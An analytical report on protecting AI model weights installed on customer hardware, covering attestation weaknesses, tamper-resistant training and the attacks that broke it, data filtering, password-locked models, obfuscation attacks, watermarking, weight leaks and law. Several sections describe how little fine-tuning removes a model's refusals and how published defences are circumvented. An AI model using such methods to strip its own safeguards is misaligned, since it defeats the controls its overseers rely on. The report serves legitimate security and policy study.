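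NVIDIA publishes no full specification for its GPUs, so it is harder to judge how many such flaws remain in them. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors signs the attestation report, because a talk at NVIDIA's own conference and NVIDIA's patents identify different ones. They point out that data travels between the main processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format and protection, which gives an attacker more places to look.

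Gu and colleagues tested whether data stayed protected on these routes and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They used a single H100, so their experiments are less informative about a server that runs one model across eight GPUs. They also stress that the confidential virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU. A flaw in the main processor's TEE, such as the one in Milan, can therefore undermine the GPU's protection even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

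### Proving where the server is

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software and the processor, but not where the machine is. The Ritual engineer could download the firmware that Google uses for its confidential virtual machines, run it in a basement, and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that anyone who relies on such machines has to trust the place where the hardware is kept.

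*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence of the machine's location. The cloud company certifies the TPM in each of its servers, and the verifier requires reports from both the TPM and the TEE and checks that they describe the same machine. Someone running a processor outside the data centre has no TPM certified by the cloud company, and cannot use a report from a TPM inside it because the two reports would describe different machines. The paper's prototype runs on Google's cloud with Intel's TDX.

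The cloud company's certificate works because the company is a third party with no interest in the dispute. Rezabek and colleagues assume that it would lose more from attacking its own servers than it could gain. If the server belonged to a bank, the bank would issue the certificate itself, and would be proving that the model is running in the one building where the bank can open the server's case. Such a certificate would make sense only if the bank rented space in somebody else's data centre and its own staff could not reach the server alone.

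A list of approved processors is simpler. The provider records the unique identity of the processor in the bank's server before delivery, and its key service refuses any processor not on the list. An outsider can still buy a similar server second-hand and extract its key, but the resulting reports would carry the wrong identity. The list therefore reduces the possible attackers from anyone with $1,000 to people with physical access to one of the 20 customers' servers. It cannot exclude the bank, because the bank's processor is on the list.

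With endorsement by an organisation, a signed statement from the machine's owner replaces the provider's list. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format in which an owner vouches for a particular Intel machine. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with a key that identifies the company. Sakurai's design works with processors from several manufacturers and adds about five milliseconds to a check. The organisation can also withdraw its endorsement of a compromised machine at once, without waiting for the manufacturer.

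Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A bank's endorsement would reassure its depositors that their questions were going to a server the bank controls, but the provider would have only a promise from the bank, which is the party it wants to check.

According to the Ritual engineer's essay, a factory reset on Intel's system gives the machine a new identity and invalidates old endorsements. The provider's technician could reset the server at installation and approve only the new identity. A signing key that somebody had extracted while the server was in a warehouse would then be useless, although the bank could still extract the new key later.

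### Cases, seals and inspections

A tamper-evident case shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responding case also destroys the secrets inside. The attacks on memory require physical access to the modules, so a good case would address those attacks.

Petrie and colleagues propose a tamper-responding case that would enclose both the AI chip and its memory. If someone tried to open it, the case would wipe the secrets, including the private key that signs the chip's reports. It could also blow many tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The detection system would be separate from everything else inside, so nobody could set it off remotely.

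With such a case, the bank could no longer attach an interposer without losing the key it was trying to steal. Petrie and colleagues want the case to withstand determined governments, and they list several unsolved technical problems. The case would also have to cover the main processor and its memory, because the attack on attestation starts there. If it covered only the GPUs, the bank could still forge the processor's reports.

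An ordinary server is hard to enclose in this way because it needs a lot of cooling and staff normally replace failed memory modules and fans themselves. If a technician opened the wrong panel or a sensor failed, the bank would lose its model until the provider repaired or replaced the server. The provider would have to deliver spare servers or accept a contract that allows such interruptions.

Seals are cheaper and can go on an ordinary server today. The provider's technician puts numbered seals on the case and checks them at each visit. Unannounced visits are unlikely to catch anyone during an attack. If the attack takes 15 minutes and the technician makes one brief visit at a random time each month, the chance of arriving during it is about 1 in 2,900. The inspection therefore depends on the seals, and the bank has a month to study, copy or carefully replace them.

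Even if the technician finds a broken seal, someone may have stolen the weights weeks earlier. The provider can then stop renewing the lease, withhold its next model and take the bank to court. Inspection therefore detects and deters theft but doesn't prevent it. It works best when the customer expects to need the provider again.

### Who would open the server

Almost any customer could afford the equipment for an attack, so the risk depends on who would want to carry one out. An established bank would need an engineer with the right skills, a manager willing to approve the attack and several people who could keep it secret. The bank would save at most the price of a licence, and its regulator could find out. Most banks would probably not consider this worthwhile.

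A company set up to obtain the weights has no reputation to protect. It could pay for a year's licence, install the server, take the model and disappear. A rival AI developer or a government might work through such a company. The provider's best defence may be to check who its customers are before it delivers anything.

Governments can also pressure an honest customer. The Ritual engineer's essay discusses secret legal orders such as US national security letters. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. They are demands for records and do not require anyone to attach an interposer. But a provider that installs its model abroad has to consider whether the local government could seize the server or order the customer to open it.

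A customer that wants to remove the safety filter may need the model for only one forbidden task, and might not care about losing the contract afterwards. A dishonest employee could have the same motive, but would need both physical access and control of the host. The bank can make this less likely by giving these powers to different people, which also protects the provider.

The provider also has to consider the risk across all its customers, because a single leaked copy can be shared with anyone. If each of 20 customers independently had a 2% chance of extracting the weights while the model was on sale, the chance of at least one extraction would be about 33%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why a risk that seems acceptable for one bank may be too high across all customers if misuse of the model could do great harm.

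## Safety behaviour and licence locks built into the weights

A customer who extracts the weights can run them with other software, without the launcher, the filter or the key service. Any condition that still applies has to be part of the model itself. Researchers have worked on four designs:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests.
- Tamper-resistant training makes refusals, or gaps in the model's knowledge, harder to undo by retraining.
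- Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.
- A lock makes the model work properly only with a secret, such as a password or a key in protected hardware.

Only a lock could also enforce a licence, because the other designs have the same effect whether or not the customer has paid.

A design that can be broken can still be useful if undoing it takes more effort or money than getting a comparable model elsewhere. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *TamperBench* that the best models with published weights are only several months behind the best closed ones. A customer who can use a published model for a task the provider forbids has no reason to attack the provider's model.

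### Refusals taught in training

A language model gains most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. The provider then trains it on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. This second stage changes how the model responds but removes little of that knowledge.

Anyone who holds readable weights can remove the refusals with little computation by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of chosen examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a handful of training steps is enough. In each step, the training software processes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights.

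Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a published model the same size as the bank's, on 64 harmful examples. The fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully compliant, specific and convincing answer.

The computing costs almost nothing. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each word piece. If the 64 examples have 500 word pieces each, and each of the bank's eight GPUs performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one pass through the examples takes about three seconds. Even 30 attempts of 50 passes each would take under an hour and a half. Training another model or licensing one for a year would cost far more.

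An honest customer can also weaken the refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A bank that adapts the model to its own documents should therefore retest the refusals afterwards. Fine-tuning would not change a separate filter, since the filter is not part of the retrained weights.

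### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as training that garbles what the model knows about a dangerous subject.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
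3. The training software measures how much of the dangerous knowledge the attack has recovered.
4. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving the model's other abilities.

For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the last three steps 750 times. In mathematical form, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

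Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that grows as the attack succeeds, and E averages it over different attacks. L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between the penalties, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

One choice of L_TR penalises the model whenever the attacked copy predicts dangerous text accurately. Training with this penalty produced a model that disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its probability over many possible next words. This impeded the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

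They tested the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows the biology results for an eight-billion-weight model, with the score after attack averaged over 26 kinds of fine-tuning. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge.

| Model | Weapons-related biology before attack | After attack | Other subjects before attack |
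|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU hid the knowledge from ordinary users, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better on average, but it lowered scores on other subjects by almost 13 percentage points.

An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so the average result is a poor measure of a safeguard. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on a published TAR model five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored over 60%, close to the undefended model.

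Qi and colleagues also found that part of TAR's protection came from making the attacker's training unstable at the start. A small change to the training settings avoided the instability and made the attack succeed reliably. RepNoise, another defence, failed in a similar way when they repeated the attacks on it.

The table understates the side effects. The newer of two TAR models scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

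Qi and colleagues say that developers should specify which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as makers of safes do. For example, a safe with a TL-15 rating resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The TAR paper first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but a later version, which cites these tests, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

The newest results are also discouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to eight billion weights, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each attack and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most a tenth, since a badly damaged model would be of little use to an attacker. Every model could still reach a harmfulness score above 0.74. The TAR defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model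 with TAR scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

They also themselves added seven defences to other models, and none withstood a full-strength attack without ruining the model. Some did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. One defence, Booster, reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. This attack resembles a bank fine-tuning a model on its own records without noticing that a few are unsuitable, so such a defence might prevent such accidents.

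An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked defended models using well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also objects to testing defences only against retraining. People who host a model themselves can change its prompts or the numbers it computes internally while it runs, which takes far fewer resources than retraining.

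### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

These defences are weak partly because the model still contains the knowledge they suppress. Data filtering removes the material before the model can learn from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word pieces. They trained some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The filter first looked for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. About 8% of the documents contained at least two of them. The stricter version discarded all of these documents, while the other used a small language model to readmit harmless ones in the last stage of training. Of the versions whose computing needs they estimated, even the most demanding added less than 1% to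 the computing needed for training.

A model can guess well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

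The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards could withstand.

Each attack still took only about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), compared with about 15,600 to train one of the models. An attacker who used 1% of the training compute could therefore fine-tune for more than four times as long as the longest test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could easily run more.

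They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP tests and their accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

For the bank's model, the computing times would look like this, assuming the same GPU speed as before and enough memory:

| Task on the bank's eight GPUs | Word pieces | Time |
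|---|---|---|
| One pass through 64 examples to remove refusals | 32,000 | 3 seconds |
| The fine-tuning that *Deep Ignorance* tested | 300 million | 9 hours |
| Twenty times as much fine-tuning | 6 billion | 1 week |
| Training the model from the beginning | 15 trillion | 50 years |

The 15 trillion figure is an assumption about how the provider trained its model. The times are estimates of how long each amount of training would take, but nobody has measured how much training is needed to restore filtered knowledge to a model this large.

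The evidence on how resistance changes with model size is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual word pieces from the training data instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. It reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, and calls for tests on models with more than seven billion weights. *DETER* (2026) studies suppressing a subject during the first stage of training so that the model needs more fine-tuning to learn it later.

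*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives a less favourable example, using models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins filtered out of the training data. The two smallest fully recovered the lost capability within 500 fine-tuning steps. This took less than 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one of the bank's GPUs could do in under a minute and a half. The result shows that filtering is not durable in itself, but these models were thousands of times smaller than the bank's, so it is weak evidence of how long a large language model would resist fine-tuning.

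### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question.

Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, can reduce the model's ability to use dangerous information in text that an attacker supplies. On its own, it wears off quickly, even under harmless fine-tuning. None of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

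O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when the model is good at explaining technical papers or finding connections between them. A filter makes the customer find the dangerous information elsewhere, but the model can still help apply it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. Computer security looks like a difficult case, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. If the bank wants the model to help its programmers, the provider can't remove those skills.

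The provider also has to decide what to filter before it trains the model. Anthropic can offer the same underlying model with stronger or weaker safeguards, but a provider that wanted both a filtered and an unfiltered model would normally have to train two. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a possible alternative, SGTM, which steers knowledge of a chosen subject into particular weights during training so that the developer can remove it afterwards. In principle, the provider could keep the complete model on its own servers and install the reduced one at the bank. SGTM also tolerates mislabelled training data better than filtering does.

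For the bank's provider, the main advantage of filtering is that it works without a clock, a connection or a trusted processor. If someone steals the weights from the bank, the stolen copy also lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. But filtering does not protect the provider's revenue, because a thief who wants the model for banking work hardly needs that knowledge.

### Passwords learned in training

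A licence lock built into the weights would have to make the model behave differently for customers who have paid. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The models were trained to test how well researchers can uncover hidden abilities, but a provider might consider using the same method as a licence lock.

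Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples often restored the locked abilities, even when the examples covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for better answers) often restored them without such examples, though less reliably.

An attacker can unlock a password-locked model without guessing the password, even though a long password might be as hard to guess as an encryption key. The locked ability is already in the weights, and fine-tuning only has to make the model use it without the password. This is likely to take closer to the three seconds in the table than to the 50 years.

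A licensed bank would not need to undo the lock, because it would already have the password in order to use the model. It could keep using the password after the licence expired or give it to somebody else. The provider could train a different password into each customer's copy to find out who had leaked one, but none of the passwords would expire. A password lock might delay a thief who has the model file but lacks the skill to fine-tune it.

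### Splitting the model between a TEE and a GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hold the secret instead, as in the obfuscation schemes where the GPU multiplies with disguised weights and the TEE corrects the results. Unlike a password, the secret never reaches the customer, and the TEE can stop correcting the results when the licence expires.

Early versions divided the model between the TEE and the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) sorts 15 earlier designs by which part they put in the TEE. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and some designs protect the first layers, some the last, and others a random selection of middle layers or the largest weights. The rest of the model stays readable on the GPU. If the provider adapted a published model, the bank may be able to replace the protected parts with the published layers and repair the result by fine-tuning.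 It would then pay for some fine-tuning instead of training a whole model.

The remaining group in that survey scrambles the weights outside the TEE, as in the earlier example of shuffled columns. A calculation shows how a scheme can hide both the weights and the data. Suppose one secret weight is 3. The provider multiplies it by 4, a number stored only in the TEE, so the GPU receives 12. To process an input of 5, the TEE adds a random number, 2, and sends 7 to the GPU, which returns 7 × 12 = 84. The TEE subtracts 2 × 12 = 24 to remove the effect of the random number, then divides by 4 to get 15, which equals 5 × 3.

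For a real model, calculating the effect of fresh random numbers (the 24 in the example) takes as much work as the GPU's own multiplication, so the TEE would gain nothing by using the GPU. Designers therefore calculate some of these effects in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines the weaknesses of this shortcut. If the TEE has only a limited stock of random numbers, it has to reuse them. The bank's administrator, who can see everything the GPU receives, can then cancel the disguise by subtracting one disguised input from another that used the same random number.

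Attackers have also broken several ways of scrambling the weights. The ArrowMatch attack uses the column matching described earlier, and also works on rescaled columns. A newer scheme, ArrowCloak, counters this by adding a secret vector to the columns before shuffling them, so that they no longer point in the same directions as the published ones. All the columns share this vector, which leaves a regular pattern in the scrambled weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) uses such a pattern to break ArrowCloak.

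*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* generalises these separate attacks. It describes the common disguises in a single algebraic form, derives a systematic attack on the whole family, and proposes two new disguises that remove the patterns the attack relies on. The new disguises may last longer than earlier ones, but the paper dates from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack them.

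ArrowMatch depends on comparison with a similar published model, which the attacker won't have if the provider trained its own model and never released a related one. If the provider adapted a published model, the bank could already download the original for free, so a successful attack would gain it only the provider's improvements. That may still be worth the effort if the improvements took expensive data or expert work.

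Splitting the model also slows it down, because data has to travel between the TEE and the GPU many times, even though the TEE's share of the arithmetic can be negligible. For illustration, suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer needs four exchanges, and each exchange takes 50 microseconds. The 320 exchanges then add 16 milliseconds for every word piece. If the GPUs would otherwise take 10 milliseconds, the model runs at less than 40% of its normal speed. Designs such as *Amulet* (2025) aim to make protected models faster.

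The bank could lose less speed by running the whole model in confidential mode on recent GPUs, where measured losses range from about 1% to 27%. A split model makes more sense on phones and older GPUs that have no protected memory. Either way, the secret is in a TEE on the customer's premises, so someone who can open that TEE can also unlock the weights.

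## Contracts, tracing and keeping the model off customer hardware

A provider that cannot be sure its technical protections will hold can still try to trace leaked copies, inspect the customer's records and write penalties into the contract. It can also sell access over the internet instead of installing the model on the customer's hardware.

### Marking each customer's copy

The provider can trace a leaked model to one of its 20 customers if it has given each of them a slightly different copy.

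Suppose it secretly picks one million of the model's 70 billion weights. For each customer, it draws a random list of a million plus and minus signs, and moves each chosen weight up or down by 0.0001 to match. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the change has no noticeable effect on the answers. When a copy leaks, the provider calculates a score for each customer:

score = average of (leaked weight − original weight) × that customer's sign

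Every term is 0.0001 for the customer whose copy leaked, so the score is also 0.0001. For the other 19 customers, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the score is close to zero.

A watermark spread over this many weights is hard to remove by accident. Compressing the model might change each weight by about 0.002, twenty times the size of the mark, but averaging a million random errors shrinks them by a factor of 1,000 (the square root of a million), to 0.000002. The guilty customer's score is still 50 times larger than this remaining noise. To hide the mark with random noise, a thief would have to add errors larger than the weights themselves, which would ruin the model.

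Customers have a better chance of avoiding identification if they work together. If two of them average the weights of their copies, each one's score falls by half, which is still high enough to identify both. If all 20 did so, each score would fall to 0.000005, barely above the noise. A thief can also train a new model on the marked model's answers, and the new model won't contain the marked weights.

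The provider needs the leaked weights to calculate these scores, but a thief who rents out the model as an online service doesn't publish them. A behavioural fingerprint works through such a service. The provider trains the bank's copy to answer a meaningless secret phrase with the same ten random words, and can then test any suspicious service by entering the phrase. However, fine-tuning may erase the response, and the operator can block odd-looking inputs.

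A vendor can also mark the text that its model writes. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two before each word, and favours words from one part. If the parts are equal, about 100 of 200 words in unmarked text would come from the favoured half, and a count of 130 or more would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. But the program that runs the model usually adds the mark, so anyone can avoid it by running the weights with other software. An honest bank may also dislike that an outsider with the key could recognise its letters and reports.

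### The Mistral leak and a newer case

An unidentified model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online in January 2024 and quickly attracted attention after a leak on the forum 4chan, The Decoder reports. In most early tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model that the French company Mistral had released openly. VentureBeat quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

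Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. Even if it had, Mistral could not recover the copies that people had already downloaded. Mistral had built the model on Meta's published Llama 2, and Mensch played down the loss. He did not demand that the uploader remove the file, and suggested only that they might consider attribution.

A watermark identifies the customer's copy but not the person who leaked it. The customer could blame an employee or an intruder, which might be true. A provider that relies on a watermark therefore needs a contract that makes the customer responsible for any leak of its copy, whoever caused it.

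In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview and had been using it continuously since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, and said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The group apparently had access to the model rather than a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut it out, an option Mistral did not have.

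None of the marks helps if the customer never publishes anything. If the bank copies the weights to a second server and uses them only for its own staff, no outsider sees the weights, the secret response or the text.

### Audits and logs

The contract can give the provider the right to inspect the server and its records. The bank's administrators control those records, so the provider needs a log that shows when someone has altered it.

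In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an entry changes every hash after it. The bank's administrator could recalculate those hashes, so the provider's technician copies the latest hash at each monthly visit and checks at the next visit that the log still contains the entry with that hash. The bank can't edit entries from before the last visit unnoticed, but it can still rewrite those made since. If the entries contain hashes or encrypted text, the technician can check the log without reading the bank's questions.

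Such a log can reveal changes to its entries but not requests that bypassed it. The technician can look for those requests indirectly by comparing the log with GPU usage. If the log lists one million requests and each normally takes four GPU-seconds, the GPUs should have been busy for about 1,100 hours. A usage counter that shows 3,000 hours would need explaining, although the administrator may be able to change the counter too. A second server that the provider does not know about would not appear in either record.

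An audit also depends on the customer granting access. A bank that has signed an audit clause will probably honour it, perhaps after several weeks' notice, but a defence ministry can refuse to let a foreign technician into a classified building.

Private misuse is therefore most likely to be exposed by a person, such as a former employee or one of the bank's own auditors. If five people know about the second server and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%.

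### Circumvention law in the United States

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or deactivating the measure, without the copyright owner's permission. The section also bans trade in tools made for circumvention.

This rule seems to fit encrypted weights with a controlled key, but not a licence check on unencrypted weights. Lexmark's printer software used an authentication step to block other companies' toner cartridges. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court held that this step did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory. The bank can read an unencrypted 140 GB file from its disk just as easily,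 so the law may give the provider the least help where its technical protection is also weakest.

It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights at all. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process sets the weights. Copyright is more likely to cover the launcher and the filter program, because people usually write much of their code.

A safety filter is harder to bring under section 1201 than a licence check. The bank already has permission to use the model and the filter only limits what the bank may ask, so removing the filter probably does not circumvent an access control. The provider has a stronger case if it releases the decryption key only when the filter is in place, because running the model without the filter would then require decrypting the weights without permission. Fine-tuning readable weights to remove the refusals does not bypass any technical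 protection.

The courts also disagree about how far the ban extends. The Federal Circuit held in 2004 that circumvention is illegal only if it has a reasonable relationship to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010.

Several exceptions could matter to a customer:

- A lawful user may circumvent protection to learn what is needed to make an independently written program work with the protected one.
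- Researchers may study encryption under certain conditions, and a computer's owner may authorise good-faith security testing of it. The bank owns its server, so it could authorise a test, but this would not cover everyday use of an unfiltered model.
- US government agencies and their contractors may circumvent protection in authorised investigative, security and intelligence work.

The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to section 1201 every three years. In 2024, the Librarian renewed one for security research but refused a new one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201.

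A provider that cannot prove its losses can ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which is trivial compared with the price of a large model. Deliberate circumvention for financial gain is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

### Circumvention law in the European Union

The EU has separate rules for computer programs and other works. The 2009 Software Directive requires member states to act against people who distribute tools whose sole purpose is to remove a program's protection, or who possess such tools for commercial purposes. It does not require member states to ban the removal itself. Under the directive, a contract cannot take away a lawful user's right to observe, study and test how a program works, or to decompile it where this is essential for interoperability.

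For films, music and most other works, the 2001 Copyright Directive requires a ban on both circumvention and the tools for it. Its preamble says this protection should not hinder research into cryptography. Model weights are not obviously a program or a creative work, so it is unclear whether the rules for programs or those for other works apply to them, if either do.

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice made software copyright less useful to a provider. Sony had sued the maker of cheat software that changed values a PlayStation game stored in memory, but not the game's code. The court held that this did not infringe the copyright in the program. A bank that changed only its filter's danger threshold in memory, from 0.8 to 1, could make a similar argument.

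A contract is the most direct way to prohibit the removal of a filter in either jurisdiction. It can forbid disabling the filter, fine-tuning the model and copying the weights, whether or not copyright covers them. But a breach is hard to remedy, because damages normally compensate the provider for its own loss, and the provider may have lost very little when someone uses an unfiltered model to attack a third party. The contract can set an agreed sum in advance, but courts in many countries will reduce or refuse to enforce a disproportionate sum.

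### What the EU AI Act asks of a customer who modifies a model

The AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on their providers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The customer's duties, such as documentation, then cover only the modification.

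If the provider trained the bank's model on 15 trillion word pieces, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Removing the model's refusals with fifty passes through the 64 examples takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, three million times less than that third. Deleting the separate filter takes no training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) objects more broadly that compute thresholds in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom attach duties to a model's training and none to how anyone runs it afterwards.

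The Act is stricter about high-risk uses, which include assessing whether a person is creditworthy. If the bank turned a general-purpose system into a credit-scoring system, it would take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The same would apply if it substantially modified a system already approved for credit scoring. Removing a filter that the system needed to meet the Act's requirements could count as a substantial modification. A bank that only uses a high-risk system must still follow the provider's instructions.

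These high-risk duties, which are not yet in effect, would not cover an assistant that helps the bank's staff write emails. Removing the assistant's filter would breach the contract but probably not the Act. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### A deterrence calculation

A customer that could remove the checks might weigh the decision like this:

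expected gain = value of unrestricted use − cost of removal − probability of detection × penalty

The table applies the formula to three customers, using invented figures in millions of dollars. The penalty includes everything the customer would lose if caught, such as damages, legal costs and future business.

| | Bank | Company set up to steal the model | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of unrestricted use | 2 | 20 | 500 |
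| Cost of removal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Probability of detection | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Penalty | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Expected gain** | **−3.1** | **+19** | **+492.5** |

The bank is better off not bypassing the checks. Its 10% chance of being caught comes from the five people who know about the second server, and deterrence works as long as that chance stays above 3.8%, which is the $1.9 million gain divided by the $50 million loss. If only one person knew, the chance would be 2% and the bank could expect to gain $0.9 million, so deterrence would fail even for a customer with a great deal to lose.

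A company set up to steal the model would probably be caught, but that hardly matters to it, because a court can't collect more than the company owns. The provider could demand a large deposit before delivering the model, which the company would forfeit if caught.

The state gains even if detection is certain. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to reach $9.9 billion to cancel the expected gain, and it is hard to see who would impose it. In 2008, a US appeals court ruled that the federal government had not waived its immunity from claims under section 1201. A state can also keep the chance of detection low by punishing people who reveal what happens in a classified programme. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

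The formula assumes that whoever decides also bears the penalty. This was not true of the employee who leaked Mistral's model. The employee had no licence fee to save, and the employer was the party to the agreement.

A state may also have no need to remove anything in secret. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits that prohibited the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened either to bar the company from defence work as a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He chose the first. Anthropic expected that this and the related bans could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026,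 so the large penalty in this dispute fell on the provider.

### Hosting the model, and two agreements with the US military

A provider that hosts the model never gives the customer the weights. It can watch for misuse, replace a weak filter for everyone at once, and close an account. Customers can still collect the model's answers to train an imitation, and the Mythos case suggests that outsiders may gain unauthorized access. But the provider can respond to both, which it could not do if the model ran on an unconnected server.

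Two companies' arrangements with the Department of War show how much depends on who operates the software. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security, reached the Department through partners' platforms, including cloud services. The court's order describes what Anthropic could do once it had supplied the model, and the government did not dispute this account:

- Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, or read the Department's prompts.
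- A monitor gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.
- To change the model, Anthropic had to train and supply a new one, which the Department and the cloud companies tested before use.
- The usage limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

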